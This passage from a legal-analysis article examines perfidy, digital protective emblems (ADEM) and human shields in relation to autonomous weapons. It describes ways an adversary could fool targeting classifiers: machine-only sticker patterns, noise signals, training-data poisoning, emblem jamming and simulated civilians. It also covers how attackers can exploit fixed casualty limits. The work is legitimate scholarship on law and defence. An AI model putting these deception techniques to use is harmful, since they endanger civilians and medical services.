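Two years later, Kwik and Velenczei both reached a different conclusion in an article with White. They argue that a system relies on a signal, for the purposes of the ban, if the signal leads it to classify something as protected and therefore suppress an attack that would otherwise have been lawful. The ban exists to keep signs of protection working, and a false code undermines them just as much when a machine reads it. The 2026 article doesn't discuss this change of view, though it cites Kwik's earlier paper on the gap that a human-only rule would leave.

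White and colleagues also think the main weakness of machines is that they follow their rules consistently, so an enemy can probe a system until it knows exactly what makes the system hold fire. They see some merit in the argument, which they credit to Boothby, that machines may be harder to trick than people because they feel no fear, stress or pity.

Price has the stronger argument about the wording, because "believe" is an odd word for what a classifier does, but the 2026 reading fits the ban's purpose better. Price himself says that the more important of the ban's two purposes is to assure combatants that no one may lawfully exploit their respect for protected people to harm them. The defenders had built their respect for medical vehicles into software, and the convoy exploited it to harm them.

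Henderson and colleagues ask whether someone deliberately invited confidence about legal status or only took advantage of the enemy's failure to notice something. A fish-shaped underwater drone that the enemy ignores as harmless is closer to camouflage than to perfidy. Because this test concerns the deceiver's intentions and not whether a machine can believe, it can give the same answer whether a sailor or a sonar program overlooks the drone.

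### Operators, hidden patterns and unknown labels

If an operator who has to approve every strike sees "medical convoy" on the screen and cancels it, Price's requirement of human confidence is met. Kwik already thought in 2024 that it was easier to argue that such cases involve perfidy. The operator doesn't have to be one of the people the convoy later attacks, as the email example shows.

But if a human must believe the lie, the answer depends on how the deployer designed its software. If the software removes medical vehicles from the target list before the operator sees it, no one forms any belief about this convoy. The adversary sends the same codes for the same purpose and kills the same number of people under either design, and it usually can't know which one the other side uses. It would be strange for the legality of its conduct to depend on the design.

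A fake can also work without any sign that a person would recognise. White and colleagues imagine a convoy that transmits what seems to be random noise, which causes the enemy's system to identify it as a medical convoy. In another of their examples, a program operating in computer networks spares an enemy because it associates the enemy's traffic pattern with a humanitarian organisation. Price discusses stickers that people can't perceive but that a weapon mistakes for a red cross. When a convoy sends public humanitarian codes, a lawyer can at least argue that it invites the confidence of anyone listening. A lawyer can't argue this about noise or invisible stickers, because they mean nothing to a human being.

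Price wouldn't call the stickers perfidy, but he suggests expanding the emblem rule to cover images that are meant to look like an emblem to a machine. The expanded rule would apply even if nobody got hurt. It wouldn't cover a pattern that a machine would classify as civilian, because civilians have no emblem.

White and colleagues would call either kind of pattern perfidy if the adversary engineered the label and then exploited it to hurt people. The deliberateness test leads to the same result. White and colleagues' approach covers more of the harmful cases, but they admit that it makes the line between perfidy and ordinary electronic warfare harder to draw. It also requires proof of intent. A state could claim that its software produced the noise on its own, and investigators would need access to that software to check.

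Even on Price's view, a hidden pattern could count as perfidy if a person sees the result. An operator who reads "medical convoy" on a screen believes the vehicles are medical, whatever produced the label.

Often the adversary doesn't know which label its pattern produces, because it has no access to the enemy's system. Suppose it only wants to stop the system from recognizing its soldiers as soldiers, and the pattern on their uniforms happens to produce the label "ICRC personnel". Kwik notes that an intent to abuse the law is harder to establish here than if the adversary had chosen the label. The 2026 article also treats intent and knowledge as decisive, and Henderson and colleagues would presumably see the uniforms as camouflage. On all these views, the first use of the pattern is probably not perfidy.

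That could change once the adversary learns what the label is and keeps using the pattern to attack. If the rule depends on what an army knows, armies have a reason not to find out what the label is. White and colleagues leave open the related question of how much a side must foresee when it deploys a system that could discover such tricks on its own.

### The compliance paradox

The more reliably an army's systems respect protected signs, the more an enemy can gain by faking them. White and colleagues call this a compliance paradox.

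A sign's reliability is the share of convoys using it that are genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 genuine medical convoys and 5 false ones use the same sign, making it 95% reliable. If the false convoys succeed and the adversary increases their number to 95, the sign's reliability falls to 50%.

| Genuine convoys | False convoys | Share of signs that are genuine | Attacks that get through if the system honours every sign |
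|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 5 | 95% | 5 |
| 95 | 20 | 83% | 20 |
| 95 | 95 | 50% | 95 |

The number of genuine convoys is the same in every row, so a system that ignored the sign and fired on everything would hit 95 medical convoys in every case. As the number of fakes rises, holding fire lets more of them through, but it is just as important to the wounded.

The deployer could set its system to honour fewer signs. Suppose it now honours only 20% of them, genuine or false. Of the 95 false convoys, 19 get through instead of all 95, so the adversary has much less reason to send them. But the system also fires on 76 of the 95 genuine convoys. The deployer would do better with a system that can tell genuine signs from false ones, and cryptographic emblems are an attempt to make that possible.

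A jump from 5 false convoys to 95 is more plausible with machines than with people. Human perfidy requires people willing to commit it and take the risk. Once a false signal has worked against one enemy system, an adversary can copy it to a fleet of vehicles, and it will probably work against every other system that runs the same model.

White and colleagues use the paradox to support their reading of Article 37. They argue that if faking a sign to a machine were legal, armies would have a strong incentive to make their systems ignore the signs. Price accepts that armies might relax their standards or give up systems that are better than people at telling civilians from combatants, but he wants other rules to deal with this.

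Neither solution helps much unless it deters adversaries, and much of the damage happens even when the deception injures nobody. If the deployer spots a false convoy and destroys it before it attacks, nobody on the deployer's side gets hurt and Article 37 may not apply, but the deployer will still trust the next medical sign less. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) argues that the ban is too weak because it depends on a result, and proposes outlawing the attempt as well. Article 38 already covers much of this where the fake uses a protected emblem or signal, so the proposal would make the most difference for fighters who pose as civilians.

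### When the system is in doubt

If a sign is genuine only half the time, the deployer can't be sure whether it may fire. When there is such doubt, the treaty requires it to presume that people are protected. Article 52 sets the same rule for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. These examples are all buildings, so it isn't clear that an ordinary truck would qualify, though the people inside it would still be presumed protected.

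The United States has moved closer to this position. Caroline Krass, then the Defense Department's general counsel, announced a change to the department's manual in the Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023). The manual now describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. It also affirms that commanders may decide quickly, based on a good-faith assessment of the information they have.

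None of these rules expresses doubt as a percentage. But if a sign is wrong half the time and nothing else counts against the convoy, there is surely doubt, so the deployer should hold fire, even though this is when holding fire lets the most attacks through. The deployer can look for further evidence, such as whether the convoy came from near a hospital, and can fire once the convoy reveals itself as military, though with loitering munitions that may be too late.

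The presumption also gives adversaries an easier option than faking a protected sign. If a system holds fire whenever it is unsure, mud on a vehicle or some electronic interference might lower its confidence enough to stop an attack. This is probably an ordinary ruse even on the broadest reading of Article 37, because making a vehicle hard to identify doesn't invite anyone to believe that the law protects it. A wider ban on perfidy would therefore prevent only some of the ways to exploit a cautious system. Faking a crowd of civilians to stop a strike raises the separate question of whether this counts as using human shields.

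### Hiding a real sign

An adversary can also stop a system from recognising a real sign, so that the system strikes a hospital or an ambulance. The adversary might place a pattern next to the red cross on a roof, much as researchers used printed panels to hide cars from a detector. It might also jam an ambulance's transponder, or tamper with training data so that the system never learns to recognise a red crescent.

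Article 37 doesn't fit a case where the adversary hides an emblem. The adversary isn't inviting the deployer to trust in any protection, and the deployer ends up believing it owes less protection than it does. Article 38 is a poor fit too, since hiding an emblem isn't obviously a way of using it.

The closest analysis is Kwik's account of the civilian false positive, in which an adversary makes a weapon attack civilians. By Kwik's reasoning, if the adversary wants the system to hit a hospital, the trick is an unlawful attack on civilians and possibly a war crime. If the adversary only wants to disrupt the weapon and doesn't care what it hits, the trick still counts as an attack when the harm is reasonably foreseeable. This analysis doesn't depend on whether a machine can believe anything, so the law may be clearer about hiding a real sign than about faking one.

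The deployer still has to verify its targets. A sign helps others recognise a protected object but doesn't create the protection. Under the Protocol, medical ships should carry the emblem because they can be protected effectively only if others can identify them. Near the front line, medical aircraft fly at their own risk if the two sides haven't agreed on the flight, but each side must respect them once it recognises them as medical aircraft.

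A well-designed system would therefore need positive evidence that a building is a military target. A missing red cross isn't such evidence, since most civilian buildings don't have one. Hiding a hospital's emblem would achieve little by itself against such a system. The adversary would also need something to attract the strike, such as a dummy launcher in the courtyard.

An ambulance is in more danger when it drives among military trucks. The trucks are lawful targets, and the emblem may be the only feature the system can use to distinguish the ambulance from them. An adversary could then make the system attack the ambulance just by hiding the emblem.

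## Protected signs that a machine can verify

The red cross is a simple design partly because medics had to be able to reproduce it quickly in wartime, according to D'Cunha and Vignati, who work on the emblem at the ICRC. That simplicity also lets anyone fake it in minutes, and a radio code that anyone can transmit is no harder to fake. Since 2020 the ICRC has been developing a digital emblem, a sign of protection that a computer can read and check. It would mark the computer systems of medical services and of the Red Cross and Red Crescent.

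The emblem relies on digital signatures. The signer has two matching keys, one secret and one public. Software computes a signature from a message and the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. Changing a single character makes the check fail. An exact copy still passes, but the signed message can include the address of the server it protects. If an army copies a hospital's emblem onto a military server, the emblem still contains the hospital's address, which doesn't match the military server's.

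### How ADEM works

The ICRC consulted states and experts for nearly four years before it settled on a design called the "authentic digital emblem" (ADEM), according to its *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems*. *ADEM Core Specification* (Linker, 2026) describes two kinds of statement. In an emblem, an organisation declares that certain servers or networks are protected. In an endorsement, an authority vouches that the organisation may issue emblems and that a particular public key belongs to it. States and non-governmental organisations can be authorities.

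Suppose a hospital wants to mark the server that holds its patient records. The health ministry signs an endorsement of the hospital's key. This endorsement can limit the hospital to certain addresses and cap how long its emblems last. The hospital then signs an emblem with the server's address, a start date and an expiry date. Linker's sample emblem lasts about 31 days. The hospital can publish both the endorsement and the emblem in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's public directory for turning names like example.org into numerical addresses.

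The hospital and the ministry must also commit to their main keys in the public logs that record website certificates, so that neither can later deny having used a key. If the "hospital" server turns out to run artillery software, there is lasting evidence of who vouched for it.

An army's software checks the emblem by looking up the statements, verifying each signature and expiry date, and confirming that the emblem covers the address the software has found. The check has eight possible results. Two are "unsigned" and "invalid". The other six show whether the software could trace the emblem only to a key, to a named organisation or to an outside authority, and in each case whether the army already trusted a key involved.

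Linker suggests that an army could trust the keys of its own government and its allies. But a hospital it is about to attack will usually have an endorsement from the enemy's ministry, so the check would return "endorsed, untrusted". That result still signals protection, and the hospital can add an endorsement from a neutral state or an aid organisation that the army trusts.

Linker's rules are less clear about weak emblems. Any result except "invalid" counts as a sign of protection, even "unsigned", which anyone could produce. Yet he strongly advises against accepting an emblem signed only with an unknown key until the army has confirmed the key some other way. An army that followed both rules would honour an unsigned emblem but be suspicious of one signed with an unknown key.

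No central body issues the emblems or approves their use. D'Cunha and Vignati want to keep it that way because the authorities responsible for a hospital already decide when and where it shows a physical emblem. In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2023) prefer a central, neutral authority such as the ICRC. They argue it could revoke misused emblems, or even every emblem used by an offending side. Central control would make revocation simpler, but revoking a whole side's emblems would also remove the marking from hospitals that had done nothing wrong.

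### Why the check has to be secret

An army usually picks a target first and then checks it for an emblem. If the check alerted the target, it would warn of a possible attack, so armies would have a good reason not to check. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the check to be undetectable for emblems under the law of war. The original paper, *ADEM* (2023), calls this covert inspection. Physical emblems already work this way, since a hospital can't tell who has looked at the emblem on its roof.

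Publishing emblems in the DNS can let an army check for them without being noticed, because computers make DNS lookups constantly. How well this works depends on who else makes such queries and who can see them. Storing the emblem as a file on the hospital's own computer would be much worse, because a dishonest administrator could watch for anyone opening it.

Keeping lookups secret makes it harder to hold attackers to account. After an attack on a marked hospital, investigators may be able to show that the emblem was available at the time, but they would need a record of the lookup to prove that the attacker checked for it. Fainchtein and colleagues note that giving the hospital such a record would break the secrecy requirement. Only the attacker can prove that it completed the check, and it has little reason to do so after hitting a hospital.

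### Computers, but not yet vehicles or buildings

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on digital emblems. The group's charter, in *Digital Emblems (diem)*, limits the first standard to things with a domain name that software can look up in the DNS. The charter excludes QR codes, Bluetooth and the short-range radio chips used in bank cards. A hospital's website would qualify, but a drone that sees an ambulance has no domain name to look up. Fainchtein and colleagues list physical objects among possible later uses.

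The 1977 Protocol already allows medical ships and aircraft to identify themselves with special light and radio signals, but recognising a signal doesn't verify who sent it.

Hinck and colleagues, most of them at the German armed forces' university in Hamburg, propose a system that would let weapons check in flight whether a building is protected. In their design, a hospital transmits a radar signal. The weapon locates the source and checks a database for a protected building there. It then sends a radio query to a tag at the hospital, and if the tag responds, the weapon breaks off the attack. If the weapon can't reach the database, the researchers suggest that a person could decide.

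This is a proposal, and Hinck and colleagues report no field test. A standard digital certificate takes up one or two kilobytes, but a simple unpowered radio tag holds about one kilobyte, so engineers would have to shrink the certificate. Armies would also have to refit or retire older weapons.

### Standards, trials and state support in 2026

The ICRC launched the project's second phase in Geneva on 9 July 2026. Swissinfo's *The Red Cross plans to extend its protection to cyberspace* reports that several national Red Cross societies have tested the prototype, but gives no results. Further testing and refinement will take several years. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that this phase must also settle who may certify an organisation as humanitarian.

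The standards are at an early stage too. The IETF group must finish a list of requirements, then an overall architecture, then the protocol. It had planned to hold a final round of comments on the requirements in November 2025. That round was still open at a meeting on 23 July 2026, and the chairs hoped to move the discussion on to architecture. In *Dimensions of DIEM architecture*, Mahy (2026) was still asking how to store an emblem in the DNS and how to check its signature. The group has not adopted ADEM, which remains Linker's individual proposal.

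The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, began work on two technical reports on digital emblems in December 2025. One covers emblems under the law of war. ITU-T's *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems* gives it a target date of January 2028 and lists the ICRC, Saudi Arabia, Broadcom and Microsoft as supporters. The other considers emblems as a stopgap for industrial equipment that owners have left exposed to the internet, according to ITU-T's *LS on initiation of two new work items on digital emblem* (2026). That use could weaken the emblem if attackers began to see it on equipment with no special legal protection.

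States have given the idea limited support. In October 2024, the parties to the Geneva Conventions and the Red Cross movement adopted a resolution by consensus that encourages the ICRC to keep consulting on the emblem. China's World Internet Conference chose the project as one of its "outstanding cases" in November 2026, according to the ICRC's *The Digital Emblem* (2026). Neither step obliges an army to build the check into its software.

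States would also have to write the digital emblem into law. They could amend the technical annex of the 1977 Protocol, where they defined the flashing blue light for medical aircraft, or negotiate a new protocol, which would take longer. Laurent Gisel of the ICRC told Swissinfo that legal recognition would let the existing rules against misuse apply fully to it. Until then, it is less certain that faking a digital emblem breaks the ban on misusing the red cross.

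### What a signature can't do

A valid signature shows who issued the emblem, but not what the marked machine is doing. Linker requires issuers to mark only assets used solely for protected purposes, but the cryptography cannot enforce this. A hospital could sign an emblem for its server and later let the army store ammunition lists on it.

A genuine emblem can cover the wrong machine. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (Liskij, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest network administrator could misuse ADEM in this way without forging anything. The administrator assigns a hospital server's address to a military computer, or sends the military computer's traffic through the hospital server. In both cases, an outside attacker finds a valid emblem, because an address or a key identifies a machine only if the administrator is honest about which machine is using it.

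Liskij and colleagues put a secure chip area on each protected device. This area adds signed evidence to every encrypted connection the device opens. To check a target, the attacker plants a small program on it and has the program connect to the attacker's server. The evidence shows whether the program and the secure area are on the same device. In their prototype, this added about 144 milliseconds to each connection.

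The drawback of this fix is that an attacker must break into a computer to find out whether attacking it is allowed. In one ICRC scenario, malware looks for emblems inside enemy networks, so the fix may suit armies that break in anyway. But parties to a war must not interfere with medical services, and a hospital might not consider a planted program harmless.

A thief who steals a hospital's signing key can issue new emblems for any address the endorsement allows. Fainchtein and colleagues call for a way to revoke stolen keys or for credentials that expire quickly. Short lifetimes limit the damage from theft, but they can also leave a hospital without a valid emblem during fighting. If emblems last one day and shelling cuts the hospital's connection for three, its emblem expires before the hospital can renew it.

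The hardest case is a legitimate key holder who misuses the sign. In the Lieber Institute scenario of the convoy that releases munitions, a signature would stop an army that had only copied the humanitarian codes, but not a government that endorsed its own army's medical service and then loaded the vehicles with drones. Signatures can therefore ease the compliance paradox, in which reliable respect for a sign rewards those who fake it, but mainly against outsiders without a key. The public record of who vouched for the convoy may deter a government that cares about being caught, though only after the first attack has worked.

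Misuse may also be hard to notice. Anyone can photograph a false red cross on an ammunition truck, but Hinck and colleagues point out that people may be unable to see an electronic emblem. A drone with a poor radio link might turn away from a marked target without its operators knowing.

### Advertising the hospital

A public emblem can also help someone who wants to attack hospitals. Fainchtein and colleagues accept this risk and require that issuers be able to remove their emblems. Gisel told Swissinfo that some people might have feared in 1864 that a red cross would draw fire to military ambulances, but "the opposite proved true".

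That history is encouraging about soldiers who have some reason to follow the law, but it is weaker evidence about criminals who demand ransoms or governments that object to an aid organisation's work. These attackers often find their victims without an emblem, as in the 2022 breach of ICRC servers that held data on more than 515,000 people. An emblem reveals very little about a hospital whose name is in its web address, but it could reveal a lot about an unnamed server in a data centre or a military field hospital trying to stay hidden.

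Removing an emblem doesn't always work, because someone who saved a copy could replay it later. An enemy can also remove an emblem that the hospital wants to keep. Linker notes that flipping one bit of the signature on its way to the checker invalidates the emblem. For the radar version, Hinck and colleagues warn that an enemy could block the hospital's signal with other transmitters.

### The clinic without a signature

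Like a painted cross, the digital emblem "does not create new legal protections", as the ICRC told states at the United Nations, so a clinic without one is just as protected. Liskij and colleagues likewise say that an invalid token in their design doesn't show that a device is unprotected, because someone may have tampered with it.

Many clinics would probably have no digital emblem. According to Fainchtein and colleagues, most international medical charities use their own logos instead of the red cross, even where they could get permission for the cross. Armies owe these charities the same protection if the armies can reasonably understand what the logo means. Stéphane Duguin, who heads a Geneva foundation that helps aid groups with cybersecurity, told Swissinfo that some organisations may lack the money or skills to adopt a digital emblem.

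Suppose armies extend signed emblems to buildings, and a targeting system treats "no valid signature" as "not protected". In this example with invented numbers, an area has 1,000 buildings, 100 of them medical, and jamming or faults block one in ten registered emblems.

| Medical buildings registered | Emblems that verify | Medical buildings without a valid signature | Their share of all buildings without one |
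|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 9% |
| 80 | 72 | 28 | 3% |
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 1% |

When few clinics have registered, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a building isn't medical, because nearly 10% of unsigned buildings are medical, compared with 10% of all the buildings. As registration spreads, a missing signature becomes better evidence, and operators may start to treat it as proof. But even if every clinic registered, the system would still class ten medical buildings as unprotected.

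Those ten need not be random, because an adversary who wants the deployer to hit a particular hospital could jam that hospital's emblem. Under this rule, the signature meant to protect the hospital gives the adversary a new way to endanger it and induce a violation by the deployer.

A safer system would hold fire when it finds a valid emblem and draw no conclusion when it doesn't, as with a missing red cross. An unregistered clinic would then gain nothing from the emblem, but it would be no worse off than before.

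For people on foot, Hinck and colleagues suggest the opposite default, in which every portable weapon would carry a radio tag and an attacking system would spare any unit without one. Unregistered medics would then be safe without doing anything. Hinck and colleagues say the plan depends on all nations taking part. Even then, a soldier could pass as protected by pulling off the tag, and an army that left its tags on would be easier to target than one that removed them.

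## Human shields, real and simulated

An army that can't convincingly fake a protected sign can still surround its weapons with protected people. Human shielding means using civilians, prisoners of war or other protected people to deter attacks on fighters or military targets. Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I forbids any side to use the presence or movements of civilians to make a place immune from attack, or to direct where civilians go in order to shield its operations. In a war between states, shielding is also a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court, according to *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law*.

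People can become human shields by force, by choice or unknowingly. Schmitt, in *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law*, recounts that Iraq seized foreign citizens during the Gulf War of 1990–1991 and that Saddam Hussein called them "special guests". Before the invasion of 2003, between 100 and 250 peace activists travelled to Iraq to volunteer as shields. When fighters hide next to an occupied house, the people inside may not know that they are shields.

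Civilians who live near a barracks are human shields only if the army intends their presence to protect it, and that intention is often hard to prove. Israel's foreign ministry accused Hezbollah of using civilians as cover throughout the 2006 war in Lebanon, but Schmitt reports that Human Rights Watch found only a handful of possible cases, apart from Hezbollah positions near United Nations personnel. Such disputes matter because some lawyers would give an attacker more freedom once it decides that the civilians are shields.

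### How a limit on civilian deaths helps the adversary

Schmitt lists three reasons why human shields may stop an attacker. Commanders may be unwilling to kill the shields, or they may fear the pictures on the news. The expected deaths may also make the strike disproportionate and therefore illegal. The first two reasons don't apply to an autonomous weapon, so shields can stop it only through a rule that its designers gave it. The simplest such rule is a numerical limit on expected deaths.

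Kwik notes that some lawyers would allow highly autonomous weapons only if they can call off an attack when too many civilians are near the target. Suppose a deployer sets such a weapon to attack only if the expected civilian deaths are five or fewer. The number is invented for this example, and the limit is the deployer's policy, not a legal figure. An adversary could work out the limit by watching which targets the weapon attacks and which it doesn't, and would then know that six hostages are enough to protect a launcher.

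| | The deployer holds fire | The deployer strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody near the launcher | The launcher survives | The adversary loses the launcher |
| Six hostages at the launcher | The launcher survives, and the hostages remain in danger | The adversary loses the launcher, the hostages die, and the adversary publicises their deaths |

If the adversary does not care about the hostages, it is at least as well off using them as not, whatever the deployer does. A deployer that always holds fire rewards the tactic, while one that overrides its own limit kills six people and may commit the violation the adversary wanted. The table leaves out the ways shielding can hurt the adversary, such as the anger of the hostages' families or a later trial.

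A strike that kills six people may be legal, since a launcher about to fire on a city might justify more deaths than a parked truck. But people who see the footage won't know what the commander knew. Schmitt thinks a side that uses shields is typically trying mainly to weaken support for the enemy's war effort.

The US-led coalition said it met a version of this tactic in 2017, while helping Iraqi forces retake Mosul from the Islamic State group (ISIS). *ISIS Hostage-Taking Caught on Video; Mosul Deaths Go To Formal Investigation* (Cronk, 2017) reports that the coalition's spokesman, Colonel Joseph Scrocca, said ISIS was smuggling civilians into buildings where the coalition wouldn't see them, hoping to bait it into attacking and then use the public outcry to deter later strikes. According to Airwars, which tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, the coalition admitted that its strike on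 a house in west Mosul on 17 March had killed between 105 and 141 civilians.

Scrocca said this was no longer human shielding but "something much more sinister". Hidden civilians can't deter the strike that kills them, and a limit on civilian deaths doesn't protect them, because the system doesn't count people it can't detect. Article 51 arguably still covers the tactic, since the aim is to use civilians to gain immunity from later attacks.

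Scrocca's account comes from one side in the fighting, and that side had just killed many people. The video he cited, from 29 March, showed ISIS fighters forcing civilians into a building, so it can't show how the victims of 17 March came to be in their house. Human Rights Watch's *Iraq Civilian Casualties Mount West Mosul* (2017) documented seven other attacks, which killed at least 44 civilians, and concluded that Iraqi and coalition forces appeared to have taken inadequate precautions.

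Soldiers sometimes recognised the trap. In one case reported by Asharq Al-Awsat, ISIS fighters planned to shoot from the windows of a house and then slip next door through a hole in the wall, hoping that coalition jets would destroy the house. Browning, an American colonel, told Reuters that his side saw at once what the fighters were trying to do. Unlike an officer who knows the trick, a program that only counts people can't consider why the fighters are so eager to be seen.

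### What the deployer still owes the shields

Under Article 51(8), a side that faces human shields still has all its legal duties towards civilians, including the duty to take precautions in attack, even if its enemy breaks the ban on using them. Kwik notes that an attacker therefore can't carry out a disproportionate strike and blame the excess deaths on whoever took the hostages.

Schmitt gives the example of civilians placed at a power station that supplies a military site. The commander should consider whether destroying something else would cut the site's electricity. The alternative has to be feasible, and a commander may reasonably save scarce precision bombs for later fighting in a city, where they would spare more civilians.

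American targeting doctrine from 2007, which Schmitt quotes, allows an attack on a target with human shields if the expected civilian harm isn't excessive. A weapon with a fixed limit of five civilian deaths is therefore stricter than the law for important targets and looser for unimportant ones, since it could kill five people to destroy one truck.

### Whether a shield's life counts in full

The experts the ICRC consulted agreed that people forced to act as shields aren't taking part in the fighting, so an attacker must not aim at them. Lawyers disagree about how much weight a commander should give their deaths when deciding whether a strike would be excessive.

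Schmitt gives coerced shields the same weight as other civilians. In his view, the rules protect individual civilians and not the armies around them, so a civilian can't lose protection because somebody else committed a crime. He mentions an opposing view that an attacker should ignore coerced shields altogether, so that the enemy gains nothing from breaking the law, but he finds almost no precedent for it.

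Others would give coerced shields less weight. The United Kingdom's military manual allows for the enemy's unlawful conduct in judging whether harm was proportionate. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein would relax the test for excessive harm because he thinks no army should be able to block a legitimate attack by deliberately putting civilians in danger. The American military lawyer W. Hays Parks argued that an attacker who accepts extra responsibility for shields gives the defender a reason to keep using them. As a partial precedent, many lawyers already give less weight to the deaths of munitions workers at their factories.

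Schmitt replies that armies tend to take shields from vulnerable groups. In the 1999 Kosovo war, for example, it would have been illogical to value Kosovo Albanians' lives less because their persecutors had forced them to act as shields. He also thinks that commanders already judge proportionality partly by instinct, and that weighting civilians' lives differently would make this harder.

Parks's argument also depends on how the adversary reacts. If every shield counts in full, six stop a weapon with a limit of five expected deaths. If each counts as half a person, the adversary needs eleven. It may give up the tactic, or it may seize five more people. If it holds only ten, the weapon fires because it counts five expected deaths, and all ten people are killed.

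The legal philosopher Adil Haque makes the moral case against discounting harm to human shields in Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual*. He argues that the defender is responsible for taking hostages and the attacker for killing them, and that neither becomes less responsible because the other also did wrong. The proportionality rule compares civilian harm with military advantage, and the defender's crime changes neither amount. He also rejects the argument that discounting would deter future shielding, because that benefit is speculative and the rule counts only concrete and direct advantages.

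Haque has the better argument about hostages used as human shields. Dinstein's objection is still valid, because on Haque's view hostages can protect a target of modest value from an attack that would otherwise be lawful. But discounting the hostages' lives shifts the burden of that problem onto them, though they did nothing to cause it.

Haque also doubts that the British manual supports discounting by attackers. Its wording may be advice to a court reviewing an attack. Telling judges to acquit when the harm wasn't clearly excessive doesn't amount to telling pilots that they may cause that harm.

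Schmitt suggests a compromise in which coerced shields count in full, but the attacker may strike if it is still unclear whether the harm would be excessive. He presents this as a way to resolve doubt without devaluing anyone. The compromise would also give attackers less reason to reduce their doubt.

### Volunteers and the American manual

Schmitt regards people who choose to be shields as taking a direct part in the fighting, so they lose their protection and an attacker needn't count their deaths. Otherwise, he argues, a side could make any target legally immune just by gathering enough volunteers.

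In its 2009 guidance on direct participation in hostilities, the ICRC says volunteer shields take a direct part in the fighting only if they physically get in the way. Its experts discussed a woman who hid two fighters behind her robe while they shot at their enemy. Volunteers on a roof can't stop a bomb, and they hinder the attack only because the attacker has to count them as expected civilian casualties. The ICRC takes this as proof that the law still protects them, though it accepts that they run a higher risk of dying in an attack on the target. Its experts couldn't agree on when a volunteer takes a direct part in the fighting.

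The first edition of the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, in 2015, seemed to leave every kind of shield out of the proportionality calculation. The December 2016 revision removed the passages suggesting that commanders needn't count civilians in or near military targets, according to another article in Just Security. It also added a requirement to take feasible precautions to reduce the risk to shields, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields*.

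Haque reads the revised manual as giving coerced shields their ordinary protection, though he thinks it should have made this explicit. For volunteers, a commander may consider that the defender shares responsibility for their deaths. Some volunteers may lose their protection entirely, but the manual leaves it unclear whether shielding alone is enough. *No Good Options Against ISIS Barbarism* finds a possible legal basis in the same revision for using more force against those who use shields.

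The dispute about volunteers may have little practical effect, because an attacker can rarely know why someone is near a target. From a drone, a volunteer looks the same as a hostage. Some lawyers would discount volunteers only on decisive evidence, and Haque points out that an attacker who followed this rule would give nearly everyone full weight. In 2016 he criticized the US Defense Department's manual for rejecting any presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt. The department adopted such a presumption in its 2023 update, so it now has less room to assume that people near a target chose to be there.

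### Civilians who aren't there

An adversary can also try to deter an attack without taking hostages by making the system detect civilians who aren't there, as in Kwik's example of phantom civilians on the roof of a military compound. It might instead make the system mistake the soldiers guarding the compound for civilians. This is harder than hiding soldiers from a camera, because any label except "soldier" is enough to hide them, but a simulated shield works only if the system labels them as protected people.

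Kwik's first instinct is that this isn't human shielding, because the adversary hasn't put any civilians in danger, and preventing that danger is the point of the ban. He compares it to spreading a rumour that dozens of civilians live in empty rooms next to an arms depot. The adversary has lied but hasn't used anyone as a shield, even if the deployer believes the rumour without checking. Kwik accepts that others could reasonably disagree, and in his later article for the Lieber Institute he leaves the question open.

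The wording of the treaties supports his instinct. According to *Rule 97. Human Shields*, the Geneva Conventions, Additional Protocol I and the statute of the International Criminal Court all describe the ban in terms of using the presence or movements of protected people. Nobody is present on the roof, so on this reading the trick is a lawful ruse unless it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on perfidy.

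If the deployer holds fire, a simulated shield protects the launcher as well as six real hostages would. If the deployer strikes, the adversary loses the launcher and has no deaths to publicise. A deployer that is certain the people are simulated can therefore ignore them. The adversary can make it harder to be certain by holding real hostages at a few of its sites, where a strike based on a wrong guess would kill people.

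Suppose the deployer learns from its records that half of the civilians its system detected were fake, and decides to halve every count from then on. Eight real people around a launcher would previously have kept the weapon from firing, because the limit is five. The system now counts them as four, so the weapon fires.

The halved figure can be right on average and wrong every time, as two targets show:

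| Target | Civilians detected | Civilians really there | Halved count | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 8 | 8 | 4 | The weapon fires and eight civilians die |
| Compound roof | 8 | 0 | 4 | The weapon fires and no civilian dies |
| Both together | 16 | 8 | 8 | |

The halved counts add up to eight, which is exactly the number of real people. But no target has four people at it.

The deployer might reply that proportionality concerns expected harm, and that four is the correct expectation if a target is equally likely to have eight people or none. That reply holds only if the deployer has first done everything feasible to verify the target. A second kind of sensor might help, or an hour spent watching whether the figures on the roof ever go indoors. If the doubt remains, the operator should at least see "eight or none" on the screen instead of "four", because "four" doesn't show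 that the strike may kill eight people. Schmitt's compromise could also do serious harm if a deployer applied it to this kind of doubt, because the adversary's fakes would make every rooftop uncertain, and the uncertainty would permit the strike.

Halving the counts doesn't even stop an adversary from protecting a launcher with imaginary people. It used to need six and now needs eleven, which may take little more effort. A real family can't add members to make up for the discount, so the correction mainly removes protection from real people. An adversary that wants an outcry can also put eight real hostages where it now knows the weapon will fire.

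Kwik's argument that the trick doesn't harm civilians is therefore convincing for a single roof but weaker for a long campaign. With each fake, the deployer learns to distrust its sensors, and the people who suffer as a result may live far from the compound where the trick was first used. This still isn't shielding as the treaty defines it, so any duty the adversary owes those people would have to come from its general obligation to spare civilians.

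### What an estimate of civilian harm can represent

The weapon in these examples is hypothetical, but armies already use software to help estimate how many civilians a strike will kill. The American military set out its method in a 2009 instruction that later became public. Planners estimate how many people are in a building, mainly from the type of building and the time of day, and work out how many of them the chosen weapon would reach. If the estimate exceeds a set limit, a more senior official decides whether to strike. According to the instruction, the method leaves out passers-by and others whose presence nobody can predict.

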